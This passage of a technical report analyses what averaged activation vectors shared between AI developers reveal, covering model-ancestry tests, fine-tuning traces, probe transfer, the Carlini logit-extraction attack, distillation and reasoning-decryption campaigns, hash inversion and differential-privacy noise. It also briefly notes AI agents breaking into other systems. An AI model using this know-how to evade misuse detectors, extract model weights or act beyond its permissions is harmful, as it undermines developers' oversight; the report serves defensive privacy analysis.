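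Bersia and Gaintseva also tried to read the hidden words directly from average differences. The right word ranked high when the models were giving hints, but much lower when they were answering unrelated requests, and for some models it was no higher than chance. How easily a trace can be read therefore depends partly on the conversations in the batch. If a developer had fine-tuned a model on legal documents, a batch of flagged conversations about malware might show little sign of it.

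### Ancestry

A rival or a licensing authority may want to know whether a developer built its model on someone else's. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, developed a test for this that compares how two models represent the same texts. Run m texts through both models and put the vectors in two tables, X and Y, with one row per text. Subtract each column's average, then compute

K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

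Each entry of K measures how similar two of the texts are according to the first model, and L does the same for the second. REEF's score is the cosine similarity of these two tables:

score = tr(KL) / √( tr(KK) · tr(LL) )

where tr(KL) multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the products. The score is 1 if the models agree completely about which texts resemble each other. The models can have different widths, and shuffling the positions in one model's vectors changes nothing.

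Zhang, Liu and colleagues used 200 questions to compare Llama 2 7B with models derived from it and with unrelated models. The derived models scored 0.96 on average and the unrelated ones 0.24. One derived model had been trained on another 700 billion tokens, a third as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on, and still scored above 0.99 at the layer the researchers used for most tests.

The test is less reliable when there are many similar candidates. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) applied REEF to 22 models whose direct parent is publicly documented, with 19 candidate parents. REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 models and in the top three for 21. Its AUC for telling true parents from models of other families was 0.968, so a model from another family outscored a true parent in about 3% of comparisons.

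REEF's formula can also give unrelated models high scores if there are too few texts. If two models' vectors are pure noise with d independent positions each, their expected score on m texts is about d/(d + m), because the largest entries in both tables are on the diagonal, where each text is compared with itself. For 4,096 positions and 200 texts, this is 0.95, as high as for a real descendant. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, which is presumably why the unrelated models scored only 0.24, the score that noise in about 60 directions would produce. With ten texts, the same noise would score about 0.86. With two, any pair of models scores exactly 1. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that the scores of unrelated models fell as they added texts, and that most models' scores settled after 200 to 300 texts.

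A recipient therefore can't apply REEF to a single mean, because subtracting the column averages from a table with one row leaves only zeros. With only a few means, nearly every model would appear related to the source model. REEF also requires running the candidate parent on the same conversations, which the recipient does not have.

But if a model is a fine-tuned copy of a public one, a cruder comparison might work with one mean. After fine-tuning, each position in the vectors usually means roughly what it did before. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell true from false answers using the vectors of Llama 2 7B. It was right about 80% of the time on fine-tuned versions of that model and about 50%, no better than chance, on unrelated models. A recipient could run some flagged conversations of its own through each public model of the right width, average the vectors, and see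 which average points in the same direction as the shared mean.

The size of the traces suggests that comparing averages would often identify the public model behind a fine-tuned one. In the main model that Zeng, Zhang and colleagues studied, fine-tuning shifted the average by at most 0.59 times the length of the activations. If that shift is at right angles to the original average, the two averages still have a cosine similarity of 0.86. The largest shift across the four model families they examined was 1.01, which would give 0.70. Unrelated models should have averages with a similarity near 0 if their positions have nothing in common. The flagged conversations would also differ from the recipient's, which would lower the 0.86 and 0.70, but a model's activations tend to share a large common component, which should limit the drop. These similarities are calculated, and no experiment has confirmed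 them here. If they are right, a developer who has fine-tuned a public model should assume that one unprojected mean can reveal which model it was.

### Moving a detector between models

The classifier in the REEF experiments failed on unrelated models because their vectors have different coordinates. A linear map can correct for this if somebody has vectors from both models for the same texts. The idea is to find a matrix M and a vector c such that

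h_A(x) ≈ M h_B(x) + c

for as many texts as possible, usually by minimising the squared error. Suppose that developer A has a probe with the score w·h_A + b. Substituting the map gives

w·h_A + b ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_B + (w·c + b)

so Mᵀw is a probe for the same thing in model B. Nobody has to train it on examples of misuse from model B.

An attacker could use the same method on a shared summary. In general, a vector pointing from ordinary traffic towards misuse shows what the detector responds to, so anyone who can translate it into their own model can search for the texts that score highest along it.

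The obstacle is fitting the map. If both models have a width of 4,096, an unrestricted map requires at least 4,097 texts that both models have processed, and more if the vectors are noisy. Methods such as vec2vec do not need matching texts, but they need tens of thousands of vectors. However, developers who want to compare their models' activations would have to create such a map themselves, and every participant who received it could translate every later summary.

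A translated vector may also be harder to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models interpreted other models' activations, but one of those studies found that a model explains its own activations better than another model does.

### Property inference and model inversion

In classical property inference, the attacker trains many reference models, some on data with the property and some on data without it. The attacker then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their weights or their answers, and applies it to the target. A mean contains far less information for such a classifier than a model's billions of weights. A bigger difficulty is that reference models trained from scratch would have their own coordinate systems, so a classifier trained on their means would not work on the target's. The method becomes feasible when the attacker can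 fine-tune reference models from the same original model as the target. The twelve-trace test by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues is a small example.

It is much easier to infer a property of the batch. Suppose that a recipient with the public encoder trains a probe to recognise Russian text, and that the probe's average score is s₁ for Russian conversations and s₀ for others. A linear probe's score for the mean vector is exactly its average score for the batch, so the share of Russian conversations is approximately

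(score of the mean − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

If s₁ is 2, s₀ is −1 and the mean scores 0.2, the share of Russian conversations is 40%. Averaging does not prevent this inference. If scores within each language have a standard deviation of 1, the random error for a batch of 1,000 is about one percentage point. The main source of error is that flagged Russian conversations may score differently from the Russian texts the recipient used to calibrate the probe. The same method works for any property that a linear probe can detect, including ones the developers never intended to share, such as whether a sender appears to be a minor.

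Classical model inversion cannot be done with only a few averaged feature vectors, because it requires access to the model. The attacker searches for an input that makes the model respond strongly, for instance by giving high confidence to a class, and has to run or query the model after each change to the input. An attacker who has the weights can do this without the averages. The averages could at most guide the search, and they would guide it towards the flagged conversations instead of the training data.

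### Would a shared mean reveal the fine-tuning?

Narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's average activations, but broad chat training mostly does not. The argument for caution is that a developer who shares a mean of its model's activations also shares these traces, so recipients could learn what the developer fine-tuned the model on. Whether they could also depends on what else they have, because the researchers who read these traces had much more than a mean.

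| Method | Models the attacker must be able to run | Texts | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading words from a difference | Original, and a model in which to insert the vector | Same or similar texts for both averages | One average from each model |
| Steering | Original and fine-tuned | Same or similar texts for both averages | One average from each model |
| Activation Oracle | A copy of the original, trained as an oracle | None | One or more |
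| Comparison with reference traces | Original, and copies fine-tuned on each candidate subject | Similar texts | One average difference |
| REEF | Candidate parent | Exactly the same texts | One per text, for 200 to 300 texts |

If a company trained a proprietary model from scratch, its rivals have neither the original nor the fine-tuned weights. Without them, a rival doesn't know what each position in the mean represents and can't use any of the methods in the table. A developer who fine-tuned a public model is more exposed, because every recipient can download the original weights. A proprietary model would be exposed in the same way if its weights leaked.

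Even with the original model, the recipient does not know the conversations in the batch. It can run its own flagged conversations through the original and subtract their mean, m₀, from the shared mean, m. The result is

m − m₀ = (effect of fine-tuning on the batch) + (difference in content between the batch and the recipient's conversations)

Minder and colleagues eliminated the second term by giving both models the same texts, which a rival can't do. If the readout is "bank", "account" and "password", the rival can't tell whether the developer has been training a model for banks or has caught people impersonating banks. The rival could reduce this confusion by comparing batches on different subjects, since a trace of fine-tuning should appear in all of them.

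One average per model can be enough to read a trace, and a large batch helps the attacker. Adding conversations dilutes each one's influence on the mean, but a shift that is the same for every conversation does not shrink. If a typical conversation's vector differs from the population mean by half that mean's length, the random error in the mean is 5% of the length for 100 conversations and 0.5% for 10,000. The shifts that Zeng, Zhang and colleagues measured at their strongest points in the main model were 45% to 59%.

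A recipient who lacks the original might instead compare means from successive versions of the same model. The experiments did not test this, so the reasoning below is an inference from their results. When a developer replaces one version with the next, the mean changes because of the update and any change in the flagged traffic. If each batch has 100 conversations and the kind of traffic stays the same, random differences in traffic would change the mean by about 7% of its length, so a large shift from narrow fine-tuning would stand out. If the developer also publishes a baseline for each version, computed on a fixed set of public texts, changes in traffic do not affect the difference between baselines. That difference is almost exactly what Minder and colleagues computed, except that it covers the update instead of all the fine-tuning.

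The recipient would need a model with the right coordinates to turn this difference into words. Without one, it could learn only how much the model had changed. A small change would suggest further training of the same model. A drop in cosine similarity to near 0 would suggest that the developer had switched to a separately trained model, which the developer might not want to announce. If the developer later released the old version's weights, anyone who had kept the summaries could then turn them into words.

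Developers could avoid part of this problem by subtracting the baseline before sharing and keeping it private. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues describe the effect of fine-tuning as

h_tuned(x) = h_original(x) + μ + ν(x)

where μ is the same for every input and ν(x) varies with the input and averages to zero. Both the batch mean and the baseline of ordinary traffic contain μ, so it cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other. Traces that appear only in certain conversations would remain. Subtraction would not hide ancestry either, because the direction from ordinary to flagged traffic is likely to be similar in a public model and its fine-tuned copies.

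## What existing exchanges and commercial models have shown

AI developers already use private channels to warn one another about misuse. As far as is publicly known, they do not share feature vectors, so the evidence from real use comes from related cases: the signals developers do share, the image and video fingerprints that online platforms exchange, and an attack that recovered part of several commercial language models.

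### What developers tell one another

The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they all signed a voluntary, members-only agreement to share three categories of information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists these as vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards); threats, such as likely attackers and their methods; and capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons. A mean vector for a batch of flagged conversations would fit best under threats, which include "cyber-threat indicators". In computer security, these are usually IP addresses, domain names and fingerprints of malicious files.

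In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Two months later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that, according to people familiar with the matter, the three companies were also using the Forum to detect distillation.

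According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement lets recipients use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their monitoring or creating training data that fixes a known safety gap. A member that analysed a rival's summary to learn about the rival's model would presumably break this rule, but it could do the analysis on its own computers, where nobody else would see it.

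Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told a US congressional subcommittee that companies need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law lets them share, especially about distillation (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Meserole also recommended sharing a few meaningful signals instead of large volumes of data.

Anthropic has described its signals in slightly more detail. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata (data about a request apart from its text) and information about the attackers' infrastructure. In some cases, industry partners confirmed seeing the same actors. Anthropic says it shares "technical indicators" with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities,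 but does not define the term.

In one of Anthropic's examples, hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on a prompt that cast the model as an expert data analyst. An exchange of averages would suit this case well because the prompts are so alike that another developer could easily match their mean. For the same reason, averaging would do little to hide the template.

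In another case, one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If a developer flagged whole accounts and averaged everything sent from them, the batch would include those customers' conversations, and the average would be less useful for finding the distillation campaign.

For some attacks, a plain description is more useful than an average. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a campaign that OpenAI stopped in July 2026. The attackers copied a model's encrypted reasoning from one conversation, then asked the model in another conversation to decrypt it and write it out. Over two days, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted this pattern. OpenAI said that other companies' models had the same weakness and that it had shared information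 with groups including the Forum. A mean of those prompts might help another developer recognise similar attempts, but the developer can fix the flaw if it is told how the trick works.

In August 2026, companies including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Nvidia proposed a second exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which is still a draft. It would take confidential reports of security incidents and near misses. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says SAFE could also publish reusable tests and detection rules. SAFE is mainly about AI agents that do something they should not, such as breaking into another company's system, and less about customers who misuse a model.

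SAFE's members would have to keep records that reveal much more than an averaged feature vector. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists prompts, records of the agent's steps, tool calls and credentials among the evidence members would preserve. They would send a first confidential report within four business days, with no formal legal protection for what they disclosed. They would not necessarily send the preserved evidence to everyone, but investigators may well need the actual prompts to explain an incident.

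The Forum's announcement, progress update and 2026 brief do not mention feature vectors, embeddings or averages, and neither do Anthropic's February account or the announcement of SAFE. The information they describe is text, software artefacts, account data and written analysis. A broad term such as "technical indicators" could cover a numerical fingerprint, so the public record does not rule out that somebody has shared one.

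### Fingerprints of images and videos

Online platforms have shared numerical summaries of content for much longer. They find copies of known child sexual abuse images by comparing perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that change little when someone resizes or compresses a picture. All participants compute the hashes the same way, as AI developers would with a common encoder, so a platform needs only the hash to recognise an image that another has reported.

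The video hash TMK+PDQF, which Facebook released in 2019, is especially close to a mean vector. The published description has the following steps. The software samples a video at 15 frames per second and converts each frame to 256 numbers that describe its broad patterns of light and dark. It then averages these numbers over time:

m = (1/T) Σ zₜ

where zₜ is the list of numbers for frame t and T is the number of frames. The hash therefore does contain a time-average of frame features. The software also computes weighted averages, using sine and cosine waves as the weights, to record something about the order of the frames. To look for a match, it can compare the plain averages first and use the weighted ones to check promising candidates.

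But a video is an unusually easy batch to summarise. Its frames are often nearly identical, so the average for a clip of someone sitting still is close to the features of any one frame. The weighted averages add more mixtures of the same frames, much like the rows of a gradient in the cocktail party attack. Neighbouring frames have nearly the same weights, so they would be hard to separate, but an attacker might recover slower changes from one scene to the next. An attacker would learn less from a single mean over a batch of varied conversations.

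The best-known attempts to invert perceptual hashes used still images. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, reduces an image to 144 numbers between 0 and 255. Microsoft said that nobody could recreate an image from its hash. In *Inverting PhotoDNA* (2021), Anish Athalye hashed a large collection of ordinary images with a copy of the software that had become public, then trained a neural network to turn hashes back into pictures. The thumbnail-quality results often showed what was in the original. A network like this fills in missing detail from what it learned in training, so it may produce a convincing face that differs from the one in the original image.

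Later studies disagree about how serious the problem is. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks that need few resources could invert hashes using generative AI, and warned of the danger to people who submit hashes of their own intimate pictures to have copies removed. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) found PhotoDNA and two other widely used hashes fairly resistant. The answer depends partly on what counts as success. A blurred outline may be enough to show that a picture is of a naked person without identifying them.

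The attack on PhotoDNA became possible once outsiders had a working copy of its function, so AI developers who rely on keeping f secret would face a similar risk. Even a very small summary can preserve the gist of its input. A PhotoDNA hash has 1,152 bits, and a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has about 57 times as many, although images and text are too different for this ratio to predict how much an attacker would recover.

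### Summaries in words

A developer could also let a language model write the summary. Anthropic built such a system, Clio, and described it in December 2024. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Clio then groups similar descriptions using their embeddings, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio discards groups that cover too few people or conversations, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private information.

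Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing text to manipulate search engine rankings, the sort of campaign that developers would want to detect together. No single conversation broke the rules, but the pattern across them showed coordinated abuse.

To test for leaks, Anthropic had a model grade how much private information remained at each stage, and reported that very little was left in the final summaries. This test shows whether a careful reader would notice a private detail, but it is less informative about an attacker who already suspects that a certain conversation is in a group, or who plants conversations to influence the groups. For example, if Clio required 100 accounts per group, an attacker with 99 accounts could try to form a group around one real user.

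Google researchers addressed this weakness in a successor, *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). *Urania* groups conversations using a method with a differential privacy guarantee, then releases common keywords for each group under the same guarantee. A model writes the summary from these keywords without seeing the conversations. The guarantee limits the influence of each conversation, no matter what the attacker knows. When the researchers tried an attack on *Urania* and on a system modelled on Clio, *Urania* leaked less.

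Written summaries contain no activations, so they reveal little about the source model beyond how it writes. Employees can also read them before sharing them outside the company, which is impossible with a list of 4,096 numbers. However, anyone who obtains a summary such as "requests to decrypt hidden reasoning from another conversation" learns exactly what the developer has noticed.

### Recovering a layer of a commercial model

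*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that small numerical outputs can reveal a commercial model's design. The researchers used only the ordinary interfaces available to paying customers.

A language model's last step turns a vector of h numbers, where h is the model's width, into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a higher logit makes the token more likely to come next. If g is the vector and W is the last layer's table of weights, the logits are

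z = Wg

A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while h is only a few thousand. The long list of logits therefore contains only h independent numbers.

Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and computes the logits (a, b, a + b, a − b) from the vector (a, b). Three prompts produce the vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 2), and so the logits

(2, 1, 3, 1), (1, 3, 4, −2) and (3, 2, 5, 1)

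The third list is exactly 1.4 times the first plus 0.2 times the second. Every further prompt will also give a combination of the first two lists, so an attacker who sees only logits can conclude that the width is 2.

In general, the attacker puts the logits for n prompts side by side in a table Q. If H is the table of the corresponding vectors, then

Q = WH

and the rank of Q, the number of columns that are not combinations of the others, is at most h. With more than h varied prompts, the rank is normally exactly h. Computers round numbers, so no column is a perfect combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore measured how much the columns vary along each independent direction and looked for a sudden drop. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. For GPT-2 Small, with a width of 768, the method gave 757, because that model's vectors really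 do vary in only 757 directions.

The commercial interfaces did not return full lists of logits. But OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. A large enough bias B pushes any token into the top five. If yᵢ is the reported log-probability of that token and y_R is that of a reference token with no bias, then

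zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

For example, if a token with a bias of 50 has a log-probability of −1 and the unbiased reference token has one of −48, the first token's original logit is 3 lower than the reference token's. Each query reveals the logits of four tokens relative to the reference, and the attacker repeats this until it has enough of the list.

OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try the attack on five models and confirmed that the widths they found were correct.

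| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues also recovered the last layer's weights for ada and babbage, except for one ambiguity. For any invertible h × h table G, the tables WG and G⁻¹H produce the same logits as W and H, so the attacker cannot tell which pair is real. They did not extract the last layers of the other three models, in order to protect the weights, and they withheld the widths of the GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request.

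The attack gives a rival last-layer vectors for its own texts, but in coordinates that differ from the real ones by the unknown table G. Because of this ambiguity, the rival could not yet compare those vectors with a last-layer mean that the developer shared in the real coordinates. For a width of 2,048, G has about 4.2 million entries, and the rival would need roughly 2,048 known texts and their true vectors to find them.

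After Carlini and colleagues warned them about the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested removing the bias option, refusing requests that combine it with log-probabilities, or adding noise to the logits. Hiding the log-probabilities is not enough if customers can still set a bias, because an attacker can adjust the biases until the model outputs a different token and work out the logits from that. The researchers' best method of this kind needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available.

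They also suggested misleading attackers by attaching extra random numbers to the final vector and extra weights to the last layer. In their test, this made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

### Why a few averages reveal less

Carlini and colleagues succeeded because they could request as many outputs as they liked. To find a width of 2,048, an attacker needs at least 2,049 outputs with at least 2,049 logits each, or about 4.2 million numbers. A developer that released one averaged vector of 4,096 numbers a week would publish only 52 vectors in a year, or about 213,000 numbers. A table of those vectors would have a rank of at most 52, whatever the model's width.

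The length of an unmodified mean reveals the model's width, so the rank matters only if the developer has disguised the length. Suppose a model has a width of 3,000 and the developer uses a fixed matrix to convert its means to an agreed length of 4,096. The converted means still vary in only 3,000 directions, and a recipient could in principle discover this by collecting slightly more than 3,000 of them. This would take 58 years at one mean a week, but less than three years if the developer released separate means for 20 subjects each week. Rounding might hide the limit, since the means may hardly vary in some directions. An agreed length below the width, such as 1,024, would prevent this attack.

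Means are even less useful for recovering weights. In their attack on commercial models, Carlini and colleagues observed the direct result of multiplying by W. A mean from a middle layer comes from many layers of nonlinear calculation, averaged over conversations the recipient has not seen. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend their attack past the last layer, even when they chose the prompts. A mean also contains too few numbers. In a model with a width of 4,096, a mean has 4,096 numbers, while a single square table of weights has nearly 17 million.

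These arguments cover known attacks. The providers had offered log-probabilities and bias settings to customers as harmless conveniences, and the weakness came from a basic, publicly known property of the last layer. Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness in 2024. Shared averages might have a regularity that nobody has looked for yet, particularly if developers publish many from the same layer.

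### Would anyone notice a leak?

The lack of reported leaks from the Forum's exchange is weak evidence that sharing summaries is safe. Members seem to share other kinds of information. The exchange is also confidential, so a company that discovered a leak might tell only the other members, and a company that had exploited one would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an exchange has leaked, and that the public would hear of 5% of leaks. If no report appears, the estimate should fall only to about 49%. If the public would hear of 90% of leaks, the estimate should fall to about 9%.

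Attacks on shared summaries would be particularly hard to notice. The people who extracted reasoning from OpenAI's models had to send thousands of prompts, which OpenAI could see. A recipient of a mean vector has everything it needs for many attacks and can try them for years without contacting the sender again. The sender also cannot take the vector back if someone invents a better attack.

A deliberate test would provide much better evidence. OpenAI let outside researchers attack its models, checked their answers and then made the attack harder. Developers could test an exchange similarly. They would write conversations for the test, average the feature vectors from them, and give researchers the averages along with the knowledge a rival would have. They would then count how many conversations and facts about the model the researchers recover.

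## How well protections work and what they cost

Developers can add noise to the averages they exchange, combine them under encryption, or compute them all with the same public encoder. They can also use cryptography to find items that several of them have seen, without exchanging averages. Each method protects only some secrets, and most make shared campaigns harder to detect.

### Adding noise with a guarantee

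How much a rounded or noisy average reveals usually depends on the attack. Differential privacy sets a limit that holds for every attack. Liu and colleagues, who used it in Google's Urania, define it in terms of adjacent datasets, which differ by one record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

for all adjacent datasets x and x′ and every set E of possible results. One record can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. If ε is 0.5 and δ is one in a million, e^ε is about 1.65. An attack with a 1% false-alarm rate then has at most a 1.65% chance of detecting any given conversation in the batch, whatever else the attacker knows.

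To give this guarantee for a mean, a developer first limits the influence of each conversation by shortening every vector longer than 1 to a length of 1. Let two batches be adjacent if they differ by the replacement of one conversation, so that the batch size n need not be secret. A replacement moves the mean by at most 2/n. The developer then adds normally distributed noise to each position, with a standard deviation of

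σ = (2/n) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

This method is called the Gaussian mechanism. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the square root is 5.30 and σ is 21.2/n, which is about 0.021 for 1,000 conversations and 0.21 for 100.

This much noise almost completely defeats the basic membership test. A typical conversation shifts the mean by 1/n, which is 0.047 times σ. In a batch of 1,000 with 4,096 numbers per vector, an attacker who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 1.1% of members, compared with 38% without the noise. The attacker would also catch 1.1% in a batch of 100, compared with nearly everyone without the noise.

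The noise also affects detection. Take the most favourable case, in which two developers have seen the same campaign and their clean means are the same vector u, with length 1. If z₁ and z₂ are independent vectors of standard normal noise, the inner product of the two noisy means is

(u + σz₁)·(u + σz₂) = 1 + σu·(z₁ + z₂) + σ²z₁·z₂

The dot product of two noised means averages 1 if the original means match and 0 if they are unrelated and at right angles. Its standard deviation is √(2σ² + dσ⁴), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate and d is the number of dimensions. With d = 4,096 and batches of 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.042, so the average for a match is 24 standard deviations above zero. With batches of 100, the standard deviation is 2.9, and the average for a match is only 0.35 standard deviations above zero. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the developers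 would then detect about 2.4% of matches.

Small batches give such poor separation because the term dσ⁴ comes from multiplying one developer's noise by the other's. Once this term dominates, halving both batch sizes cuts the separation to a quarter. A recipient can avoid the term by comparing the noisy mean it receives with its own clean mean, on its own computers.

| Conversations in each batch | Noise per position | Separation with two noisy means | Separation with one noisy mean |
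|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.003 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 4.7 |
| 300 | 0.071 | 3.0 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 24 | 47 |

An exchange would need a fairly large separation because it makes many comparisons. If ten developers each submit means for 20 subjects a week, a coordinator has 18,000 pairs from different developers to check. A threshold of four standard deviations would give about one false match every two weeks. Catching 98% of true matches at that threshold would require about 435 conversations per batch, or about 130 if recipients use their own clean means. A recipient that announces a match also reveals something about its own batch, and the sender's noise does not protect that batch.

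Separation in real campaigns will usually be lower than in the table, because a mean has a length of 1 only if all the vectors in the batch point the same way. If the prompts vary enough to reduce the length to 0.5, the separation for two noisy means falls from 24 to 7.7 with 1,000 conversations, and from 0.35 to 0.09 with 100.

Replacing the cautious formula for σ with an exact calculation permits about a quarter less noise, which raises the separation for two batches of 100 from 0.35 to about 0.6. Doubling ε to 1 instead raises it to about 1.4, but weakens the privacy guarantee. Sharing fewer numbers helps more. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists partial sharing as one of four families of defence, along with secure aggregation, noise and the detection of anomalous participants. If 64 publicly chosen directions captured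 everything the developers needed to compare, the separation would rise to 2.1. But the developers would have to choose the directions in advance, and a new kind of misuse might differ from ordinary traffic in other directions.

None of this helps when an incident involves only three conversations. Urania adds noise to the size of each group of conversations and skips the group if the result is below a threshold, so it leaves such incidents out. Clio, Anthropic's system without differential privacy, has a similar rule. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example of what Clio would remove. An exchange with either rule would miss the rare incidents that developers may most need to hear about.

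### Repeated releases, customers and models

The guarantee covers one release. If a conversation stays in a rolling batch for 30 daily releases, an attacker can combine them and average out some of the noise. To give the same protection over all 30, the developer has to multiply the noise in each by √30 (about 5.5). For batches of 1,000, this reduces the separation between a match and unrelated means from 24 to 1.1. Developers can avoid the problem by putting each conversation in only one batch. Sending all recipients the same noisy copy also prevents them from averaging separate copies to reduce the noise.

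The guarantee also covers only one conversation, and a customer may have many. If a single customer can account for ten of the 1,000 conversations, hiding that customer requires ten times as much noise, and the separation falls to 0.35. A developer could instead average each customer's conversations and then average over customers, so that each customer counts once. The relevant n is then the number of customers, which is small for a campaign run from a handful of accounts, even if it sent thousands of prompts.

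To hide everything about a developer, the noise would have to mask the replacement of its entire batch. For a single developer's mean, n in the formula is then 1 and the noise is 21.2 per position, which would make the noise vector about 1,360 times as long as the mean. Merging the means of ten developers would reduce that ratio only to about 136.

Noise calibrated to hide a single conversation does little to protect facts about the model. Fine-tuning can shift every conversation's vector in the same direction, so replacing one conversation barely changes the shift in the mean. If the shift has length 0.5 and a rival knows which direction to test, the shift is about 24 times the standard deviation of the noise in a batch of 1,000. In a batch of 100 it is only 2.4 times, but averaging ten separate batches raises that to 7.5. Each conversation keeps its full privacy guarantee because it appears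 in only one batch. Differential privacy does not count this as a leak, since the rival would have learned the same fact without any particular conversation.

### Tests of noise

Chennoufi and colleagues added normally distributed noise to the mean vectors that organisations share in PROTEAN for types of network attack. The noise hardly changed detection accuracy. It made the server's reconstructions of the average attack records worse, but they remained far better than random guesses.

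The loss of accuracy may be larger for AI developers, because PROTEAN's participants also share their models' weights and would detect most attacks even without the averaged vectors. The privacy result is also hard to express as a guarantee. Chennoufi and colleagues describe their noise as differential privacy, but their formula doesn't limit the length of the vectors, so a given amount of noise does not correspond to any ε.

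Other experiments tested noise on embeddings of single texts. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per number, a common choice, greatly reduced what Vec2Text recovered and left the embeddings usable for search. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, examined why this noise works and how an attacker could get around it. Vec2Text compares the target's embedding with the guess's, and both are noisy if the encoder adds noise to everything it returns. For vectors of 768 numbers, the combined error has a length of about 0.39, compared with 0.28 for a single noisy vector. As the guess improves, this error becomes larger than the real difference between the embeddings, and Vec2Text starts adjusting the guess in response to noise.

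The researchers' attack first trains a network to remove the noise. This normally requires pairs of noisy and clean vectors, but the researchers assumed that the attacker never sees a clean one. They instead used Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates how far the denoised vectors are from the clean ones using only the noisy vectors and the noise level. An attacker can estimate the noise level to within about 1% by embedding the same text ten times. The attack then trains a version of Vec2Text on denoised vectors and denoises both the target and every guess before comparing them.

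Denoising raised token F1 from 58 to 77 on the public encoder GTR, with texts of up to 32 tokens from the same sources as the training data. Without noise, Vec2Text scored 87. The table shows results for other kinds of text.

| Texts | No noise | Noise, ordinary inverter | Noise, with denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 89 | 56 | 89 |
| Python code | 86 | 61 | 82 |
| Medical exam questions | 85 | 53 | 77 |
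| Claims about climate | 78 | 49 | 67 |
| News articles | 43 | 27 | 33 |

The noise gave almost no protection to toxic prompts, which are the closest to what a misuse detector would flag. When Wang, Cui and colleagues doubled the noise to 0.02 without retraining the attack, token F1 on the first set of texts was still 72. A public encoder would also make the task easier for an attacker in an exchange, who could compute clean embeddings of their own guesses.

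This is almost exactly the noise that differential privacy requires for a batch of 1,000. If every item in the batch is a copy of one short phishing prompt, an attacker could therefore probably recover most of the prompt's words from the noisy mean. Differential privacy allows this because replacing one copy would leave the prompt just as visible. A developer that wants to hide the prompt from other recipients needs another method.

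A mean of one conversation would need noise of 21.2 for the same guarantee, over 2,000 times the 0.01 in these experiments. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) concludes that search tolerates only minimal noise, which makes it hard to balance privacy and usefulness. As an alternative, it describes having the owner multiply the vectors by a secret number. That would hide little in an exchange, because the vector's direction stays the same and the recipient can rescale it.

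The kind of noise may also matter. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) compared normally distributed noise with Laplace noise, which produces extreme values more often. An attack recovered less text under Laplace noise at every ε tested. However, Laplace methods usually have to add more noise to long vectors to reach the same ε, so the amount of noise may explain the difference.

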